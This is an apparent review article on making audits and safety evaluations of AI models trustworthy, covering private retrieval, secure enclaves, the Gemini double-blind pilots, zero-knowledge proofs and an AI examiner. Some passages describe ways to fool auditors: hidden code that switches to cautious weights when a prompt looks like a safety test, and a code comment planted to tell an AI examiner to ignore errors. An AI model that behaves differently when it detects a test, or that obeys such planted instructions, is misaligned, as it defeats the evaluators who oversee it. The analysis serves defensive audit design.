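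Godinot and colleagues use a version called VeriSimplePIR, which also lets the auditor verify that each reply comes from the answers the provider committed to. This check protects the auditor's privacy as well as the accuracy of the replies. Without it, the provider could learn whether the auditor had requested a particular column by corrupting that column and seeing whether the auditor complained.

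The retrieval itself takes little time or bandwidth. In their measurements, one request to a 128-kilobyte database took about a millisecond and 8 kilobytes of traffic. That database could hold a million yes-or-no answers, and 10,000 requests to it would take about 11 seconds. A request took 0.12 seconds at 1 gigabyte and 3.6 seconds at 8 gigabytes. *Can Verifiable PIR Match the Online Efficiency of SimplePIR?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.66 seconds at 8 gigabytes for a newer protocol, though the two teams may have used different hardware. These figures exclude the one-time set-up. For a large model, most of the added computation would probably come from answering 50,000 queries instead of 10,000.

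Godinot and colleagues also claim that the auditor learns only the answers it audits, which matters to a provider that regards its model's decisions as a trade secret. The claim doesn't seem to hold for this type of retrieval. Zhang and colleagues explain that the auditor decrypts a whole column and then picks out the entry it wanted. If the 50,000 answers form a square grid, each column contains about 224 of them. 10,000 random requests would almost certainly cover every column, so an auditor that kept everything it decrypted would have all 50,000 answers.

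The auditor could get the same protection against tampering more simply by having the provider commit to each of the 50,000 answers separately, then naming 10,000 at random for the provider to open. The provider couldn't change its answers after committing to them, and the 40,000 unopened ones would stay secret. But the provider would learn which applications the auditor chose, including any check queries, which the auditor then couldn't safely reuse. Private retrieval is therefore most useful to an auditor that has few check queries and wants to reuse them.

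### What the safety margin adds

The provider now has to falsify answers throughout the candidate set and hope that the auditor's sample looks fair enough. Let $d_C$ be the true gap in the candidate set, $\varepsilon$ the tolerance, and $N_{\min}$ and $n_{\min}$ the sizes of the smaller group in the candidate set and in the sample. Godinot and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that, to pass with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, it suffices for the provider to change

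$$\left\lceil \left( |d_C| - \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}} \right) N_{\min} \right\rceil$$

answers. The square root is a safety margin against an unlucky sample. For a 95 percent chance of passing, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the margin in the bank's case is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 80}{5{,}000}} \approx 0.042.$$

The bank would therefore lower its gap by 0.052 instead of 0.01, which requires changing 1,297 of the 50,000 answers. With the same 20 check queries, the chance of detection rises from 8 to 34 percent.

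Those numbers make the protocol look stronger than it is. Godinot and colleagues write that a provider *must* falsify many more answers, but the theorem gives only a sufficient number, and a smaller one may work. A refinement in their appendix lowers it to 1,187. A bank that would accept even odds of passing needs no safety margin. It can lower the gap in the candidate set to exactly 0.05 with 250 changes, and about half of all random samples will then show a gap at or below the limit.

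The better chance of detection comes entirely from the safety margin. The 250 changes are five times as many as before, but they are still 0.5 percent of the answers, so each check query is no more likely to catch one. Making more changes is also little extra work, because software can falsify 250 answers as easily as 50.

The theorem's margin of 0.042 is also much wider than a cheating bank needs. With approval rates near one half, the standard error of the gap in a sample of this size is about 0.009. A bank that wants a 95 percent chance of passing therefore has to aim only about 0.015 below the limit, which takes roughly 620 changes.

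| The bank's plan | Answers changed | Share changed | Chance of passing | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit, bank sees the queries | 50 of 10,000 | 0.5% | 100% | 8% |
| Hidden sample, no margin | 250 of 50,000 | 0.5% | about 50% | 8% |
| Hidden sample, margin from the standard error | 620 of 50,000 | 1.2% | about 95% | 18% |
| Hidden sample, margin from the theorem | 1,297 of 50,000 | 2.6% | over 95% | 34% |

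A sensible cheat would choose something close to the third plan. It would then pass undetected about 78 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent in the ordinary audit. This is a modest improvement, and an auditor could raise the chance of detection in an ordinary audit to 18 percent by using 50 check queries instead of 20.

The bank needs a margin only because the auditor's sample is imprecise. If the auditor read all 50,000 answers, the bank would be certain to pass after 250 changes. A smaller hidden sample forces a cheating provider to leave a wider margin, but it also causes the auditor to wrongly fail honest providers more often. Even with 10,000 applications, an honest bank with a true gap of 0.04 would fail about 13 percent of the time.

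### Credit, COMPAS and hate speech

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on three public datasets, which cover credit card customers who may default, criminal defendants who may reoffend (COMPAS), and Twitter posts labelled for hate speech (HateDay). In each case the auditor read half of the candidate set and tolerated half of the model's true gap, and the provider wanted an 80 percent chance of passing. These are four of the seven comparisons, with 50 check queries each.

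| Data and groups compared | True gap | Smaller group's share | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, hidden sample | Detection, ordinary | Detection, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, by gender | 0.028 | 40% | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit, by marital status | 0.009 | 46% | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| COMPAS, by race | 0.164 | 34% | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, by language | 0.008 | 8% | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

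The hidden sample roughly doubled the chance of detection in most cases, but this follows from the set-up. In all seven comparisons, the theorem's safety margin was larger than the tolerance, so no provider could have met the theorem's condition. Godinot and colleagues instead counted the changes needed to remove the gap completely, while the ordinary audit required the provider to remove only half of it. Removing the whole gap means falsifying twice the share of answers with any data.

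Judging by the ordinary standard error for COMPAS by race, a provider would need only about 94 changes, rather than the 156 in the table, to get its 80 percent chance. The auditor would then detect the manipulation about 75 percent of the time, which is still better than the 68 percent in the ordinary audit but well short of 90 percent.

Detection is weakest on HateDay, mainly because the smaller group accounts for only 8 percent of the posts. A provider can close the gap by changing 26 answers out of 36,450, and an auditor would need about 1,200 check queries for an even chance of catching one of them. The gap is also tiny, but that isn't the main reason, because the credit comparison by marital status has a similar gap and a detection rate about five times as high.

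Godinot and colleagues recommend including enough members of each group in the candidate set and sampling each group separately. The auditor can also draw its check queries from each group separately. If it put 25 of its 50 check queries in each HateDay group, the chance of detection would rise from 2.8 to about 16 percent. The provider couldn't avoid this by falsifying answers in the larger group instead, because it would have to change the same share of that group.

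A larger problem is that both sides know the candidate set. If the applications in it don't resemble those of the bank's real customers, the bank can be fair to the candidates and unfair to everyone else. The auditor could avoid this by having the model work on encrypted queries, which the bank can't read, but this is still slow and expensive for most models.

### Keeping the right answers secret

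The formula for check queries assumes that the auditor knows the model's true answers. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting these from the provider's public service or paying people to label the queries. But people can supply only the correct answers, which an honest model sometimes gets wrong. The COMPAS model in the race comparison was right 67 percent of the time, so an honest provider's answers would differ from the human labels on about 17 of 50 check queries. An auditor that treated any disagreement as proof of manipulation would accuse nearly every provider, including honest ones. The public service is a better source, but many models that make decisions about people don't have one.

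In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, by Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), the auditor has a set of examples with correct labels. The provider can see every query but not the auditor's labels. To allow for honest mistakes, the auditor suspects manipulation only if the number of the provider's answers that disagree with the labels exceeds a threshold.

They prove that the auditor's knowledge of the correct labels is useless once the provider has it too. An auditor must allow that a provider could be both honest and fair, so at least one set of fair answers must fall within the threshold. A provider that knows the labels and the threshold can find such a set and submit it. A public dataset therefore can't serve as the auditor's source of correct labels.

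Secret labels don't always help either. If the correct labels are themselves perfectly fair, the auditor never detects the manipulation in their model, because making the answers look fair brings them closer to the labels. Detection becomes more likely the further the labels are from parity. (The published formula for the chance of detection has a sign error and can give probabilities above 1, but the result for perfectly fair labels holds without it.)

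In experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the provider cheated by applying standard methods for repairing unfair models only to the answers it gave the auditor, and could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 labelled queries and set the threshold at the error rate of the best model they had trained. The gap the provider could hide fell to zero in only one of four cases, recognising whether a celebrity in a photograph was smiling. Models rarely get this wrong, so the auditor could set a strict threshold. When the task was to predict from census data whether someone had a job, honest models made many more mistakes, and the provider could hide some unfairness among them even when the auditor had 5,000 queries.

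Godinot and colleagues present their protocol as a way to rely less on secret knowledge. It lets the provider see every candidate, but the auditor still needs check queries that the provider can't recognise. If the provider could recognise them all, $q$ would be zero and so would the chance of detection.

Another approach is to make the audit look like ordinary use. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), several organisations, such as hospitals or employers, query a language model using their own private records. The provider is assumed to be unable to tell these queries from customers' queries, so it can't falsify only the audited answers. The organisations then share counts of the results but not the records, so none can check another's figures. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors, adding two who invented their counts on the provider's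 behalf was enough to make an unfair model pass.

Biswas and colleagues respond by splitting the audit into rounds with a fixed number of queries and giving less weight to auditors whose counts don't fit their own earlier reports. A dishonest auditor has to keep adjusting its counts to cancel out the honest auditors' counts, which makes its reports inconsistent. In their tests, no clearly unfair model passed, even when 49 percent of the auditors were dishonest, although models close to the limit remained hard to judge. The dishonest auditors in these tests didn't coordinate, but auditors working for the same provider might well do so.

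## Double-blind evaluation in secure enclaves

An auditor that fetches answers by private retrieval hides which questions count, but the provider can still read all of them. To reuse its questions safely, an evaluator has to hide them from the provider entirely. A secure enclave makes this possible by running the model on the questions in a part of a computer that neither side can look into. In 2026 Google DeepMind let two outside evaluators test one of its models this way.

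### How two parties can trust the same machine

Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud company they don't fully trust. The company could read whatever its machines process, and it could also run a different program from the one the customer asked for and return invented results. *Double Blind Evals* explains how an enclave guards against both.

To keep the data private, the chip creates a new encryption key each time an enclave starts and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key stays in hardware that no software can read, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

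To show which program is running, the chip uses a separate private key, derived from secret numbers the manufacturer burned into it. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing control to it, from the firmware up to the application. The chip signs these hashes, and the signed report is the attestation. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

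A hash shows only that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software. To find out which, someone has to build the software from its public source code and get an identical file, which will have the same hash. Programmers call this a reproducible build. It takes care because ordinary build tools often insert details, such as the current time, that change the hash. The evaluator can rebuild the software itself or rely on people it trusts to do so. If the software has been substituted, one honest person can expose this by rebuilding it and publishing the different hash.

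Before uploading anything, each party checks the attestation's signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. Each party also sends the enclave a random number that the attestation has to include, which proves the attestation is new. The attestation contains a public key that the enclave created when it started, and the evaluator uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

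None of this helps if the software is harmful, since an enclave can correctly attest that it is running a program that copies everything to the cloud company. The operating system in an enclave therefore has no keyboard, screen or remote login, and its programs can send out only what the parties have agreed on. Users have to trust the chip maker's lowest-level software because it is secret, but it is the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't give one evaluator a special version.

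### Hiding code as well as data

*TRUCE* proposed in 2024 that a model's owner and a test's owner could encrypt their files for the same enclave, which would decrypt both and run the test. This is straightforward if both sides can read all the code. But the test's owner may want to hide its code, and the model's owner may want to hide its inference code, the program that runs the model, because it often contains trade secrets.

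*Double Blind Evals* proposes that each side may black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list. The idea is that any program is made up of smaller functions, and at some level these are too simple to contain trade secrets. A model's inference code, for example, can consist largely of calls to open-source libraries such as PyTorch, for operations like adding two tables of numbers. The list includes only functions that can't send data out of the enclave or write it anywhere it could leave from. If the hidden code calls nothing else, it can't send out the evaluator's prompts, no matter how it processes them inside the enclave.

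The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. The owner gathers its weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code, and both confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. The only privilege this brings is the ability to switch it off.
3. Each party requests the enclave's attestation and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each party uploads a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on. They can skip this if they use a standard interface.
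5. Each party uploads its real assets and its code, with parts blacked out if it wishes.
6. Each party receives the other's redacted code, with an attestation that the hidden parts call only listed functions, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one party or both, as they agreed.

### What the redaction rule leaves open

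The rule restricts where hidden code can send data but not what it computes. A programmer can write almost any calculation with addition, multiplication and comparison. An evaluator could hide a scorer that marks every third answer as dangerous, whatever the model wrote, and the scorer would pass the check. The owner would know that its weights were safe, but not that the test was fair or relevant.

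A dishonest owner has similar freedom. Its hidden code could contain a second, more cautious set of weights and switch to that set when a prompt looks like a safety test. This also takes only arithmetic. The evaluator's prompts would stay secret, but the score would be for a model that no customer uses. The owner couldn't tune the cautious version to the hidden prompts, but could train that version on public prompts of the same kind.

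The rule also doesn't control what the permitted result contains. In an audit of users' conversations, a hidden program could put a private fact about one user in the last digit of an ordinary-looking score. An owner that reads the whole program might notice this, but one that sees only a list of function calls is unlikely to. The conflict over code therefore remains largely unresolved for audits of private records. It is much smaller for a test made up of prompts, because the evaluator's program needs access only to the model's answers.

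The two sides may also disagree about which functions to put on the list. A longer list lets them write more useful hidden programs, but someone has to check that none of the functions can leak data. The functions can also reveal what is being tested. If the evaluator's hidden code calls a function that measures how similar two texts are, the owner can guess that the test compares pairs of answers.

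### The Gemini pilots

Google DeepMind announced two pilots on 27 August 2026 (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate safety test. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that is harmful in Singapore's context. The 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the British institute used only public material.

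AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed. They covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The suppliers who wrote them worked under strict confidentiality agreements, and few members of MLCommons' working groups had seen them. The test ran on Google Cloud, in an enclave with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 graphics chip. The responses left the enclave encrypted, and AVERI decrypted them for its staff to judge.

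Because people judged the responses outside the enclave, AVERI apparently had no scoring code to hide from Google. This is a simple way to avoid the conflict over code, but the evaluator receives every response in full instead of a single score. That matters little to the owner if anyone can already query the model. An owner might object if the model is unreleased, because the responses could reveal what it can do.

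Neither the technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, nor the announcements by Google DeepMind and OpenMined give a safety score or the number of prompts. The pilots therefore show that the procedure can work, but not how safe the model is or whether it did worse on hidden prompts than on public ones. AVERI was in an unusually good position to measure any such difference, because MLCommons designs its practice and hidden prompts to produce about the same score, and no developer had ever received the reserve prompts. The technical report is also not an independent assessment, because all 30 authors come from organisations that took part, and half of them work at Google.

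It does, however, acknowledge three weaknesses. One is that Gemini's inference code used Google's own functions as well as open-source ones, and replacing Google's functions would have taken too much engineering work. Some of Google's code was therefore neither inspected nor covered by the list of permitted functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but it means the pilot didn't fully test the redaction rule, the most original part of the proposal.

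The other weaknesses concern the attestation. Google's own services signed and verified the report that showed AVERI what was running. Google also publishes the expected hashes and the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because doing so requires private signing keys.

All three weaknesses require the evaluator to trust Google. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud company, and in these pilots the cloud company was also the audited party. Google could have tried to read the prompts by hiding a leak in the uninspected code or using its own service to certify altered software. Nothing suggests that it did, but OpenMined's statement that Google was unable to see the prompts is true only if Google was honest about these parts of the system. Another company could host the enclave, though Google would then have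 to send its weights to a competitor's data centre.

Even so, the prompts were much safer than in an ordinary test through an API, where a forgotten log file is enough for them to end up in training data. For that to happen in the pilots, somebody at Google would have had to subvert the system on purpose. The pilots therefore protected the prompts well against accidental contamination but less well against deliberate cheating.

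### Attacks on enclaves

Researchers have found several ways to break enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues mention side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing, and attacks that give the processor false information about which memory it is using. Chip makers respond with patches. The attestation includes the machine's firmware version, so an evaluator can refuse to use machines with outdated firmware.

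Mistakes in the software around the enclave can be just as damaging. Trail of Bits, a security company, examined the enclaves that Meta built so that an AI model could summarise WhatsApp messages without Meta reading them. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. For example, the system loaded some configuration files after the chip had taken its hashes. An insider at Meta could have used these files to start a program that logged every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid.

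The attestations also lacked a random number from the user, so an attacker who had broken into one enclave could have set up a fake server and presented the stolen attestation to users indefinitely. Before the launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues, partly fixed four, and decided not to address eight minor ones.

Trail of Bits attributes these flaws to the implementation, not to the idea of enclaves, but expects other systems to repeat them. It also warns that AMD's enclaves don't fully protect against advanced physical attacks. This is a particular concern if the audited party owns the machine and can work on it undisturbed. An evaluator with prompts about biological weapons would be wise to ask for a similar outside review before uploading them.

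### Larger models

The pilots ran on a single H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need 13 such chips. *Double Blind Evals* names clusters of enclaves linked by encrypted connections as the next step. It also states that the enclave slows computation by less than 5 percent, but this figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from the pilots. The slowdown could be larger when many chips exchange encrypted data.

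### A public record of the result

The two parties to an evaluation in an enclave can trust the result, but nobody else has a reason to. Schnabl and colleagues' design therefore publishes an attestation in a public log, linking the result to hashes of the model, the audit code and the test data. If customers later use the model in an enclave too, each answer comes with an attestation that the audited model produced it. This would reveal whether the owner had one model audited and sold another, but not whether the model behaves better when it recognises a test, because its hash would be the same during the audit and in later use.

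Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that they compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Amazon's enclaves could not use graphics chips, so the prototype ran on an ordinary processor and was very slow. The table compares it with runs on a similar processor outside an enclave and on a graphics chip with the uncompressed model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

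| | Processor, in enclave | Processor, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but that ratio is for the processor without an enclave. By their prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. If a model answered AILuminate's 12,000 hidden prompts with 200 tokens each, the enclave would need about 15 days and the graphics chip a little over three hours. They expect enclaves with graphics chips to reduce the extra cost to a factor of about five.

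The enclave can attest that it made the compressed model from the original, but not that the two behave alike. A good safety score for the compressed model is therefore only indirect evidence about the model that customers use.

Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several makers, so that people can rely on whichever maker they trust. This makes the result more credible but puts the secrets at greater risk, because the weights and the test leak if any one enclave is broken.

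### Proofs without trusted hardware

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) describes how a developer can prove that a model whose weights have a certain hash gave certain answers, without revealing the weights. But the developer has to run the model, so it sees the prompts. The method therefore can't keep a test secret from the developer, though it can prevent the developer from making up its score on a public test.

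The proofs are also slow to produce. For a language model with only 250,000 parameters, one proof took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key. Each token needs its own proof, so a 200-token answer would take more than six days if the proofs ran one after another. Newer methods are probably faster, but Llama-3.1-8B has about 32,000 times as many parameters as that model.

South and colleagues suggest a way to use the same proofs with less computation. The developer answers customers at normal speed, and a customer can later demand a proof that the promised model produced a particular answer. If customers randomly choose which answers to check, a few proofs can deter the developer from secretly switching to a cheaper model, as in the inspection game.

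### An AI examiner inside the enclave

Zero-knowledge proofs work for exact calculations, but some audit questions require judgment, such as whether a company's code does what its documentation claims. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) proposes putting an AI examiner in an enclave. The owner of the files hashes each one before the audit, so it can't change them once questions start to arrive. The auditor then sends questions to the examiner, which reads the files and replies only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

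With four possible replies, each question reveals at most 2 bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits. Rowstron concludes that an auditor can't extract a 256-bit encryption key this way. That is right for one session, but four sessions could reveal the whole key, so the owner has to limit the total number of questions across sessions.

Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers. When the auditor had the wrong paper, the system always concluded that the code didn't match it. Three other questions, such as whether the code seemed complete and tested, concerned only the code, so swapping the papers should not have changed the answers. But 18 of the 63 answers changed. Rowstron regards these as borderline cases, but an owner that failed an audit on one of them would have good reason to complain.

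The experiment also only simulated an enclave, and the examiner relied on a Gemini model running on Google's servers. An AI company would be unlikely to send its training code to a competitor. A smaller model could run entirely inside the enclave, but it would probably make more mistakes.

Rowstron's design protects the owner's files better than it protects the auditor's questions. The owner supplies each file the examiner asks for, so it can see where the examiner is looking, and after the audit it receives a log of all the questions and the examiner's reasoning. An auditor that reuses its questions therefore has to assume that the owner has prepared for them.

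An owner could also use a comment in its code to tell the examiner to ignore any errors. The system can't prevent this, but it keeps a signed record of everything the examiner read. Rowstron hopes the record will deter cheating. However, only the owner can decrypt the full log, so an auditor that suspects a planted instruction would need the owner's cooperation or a court order to read it.
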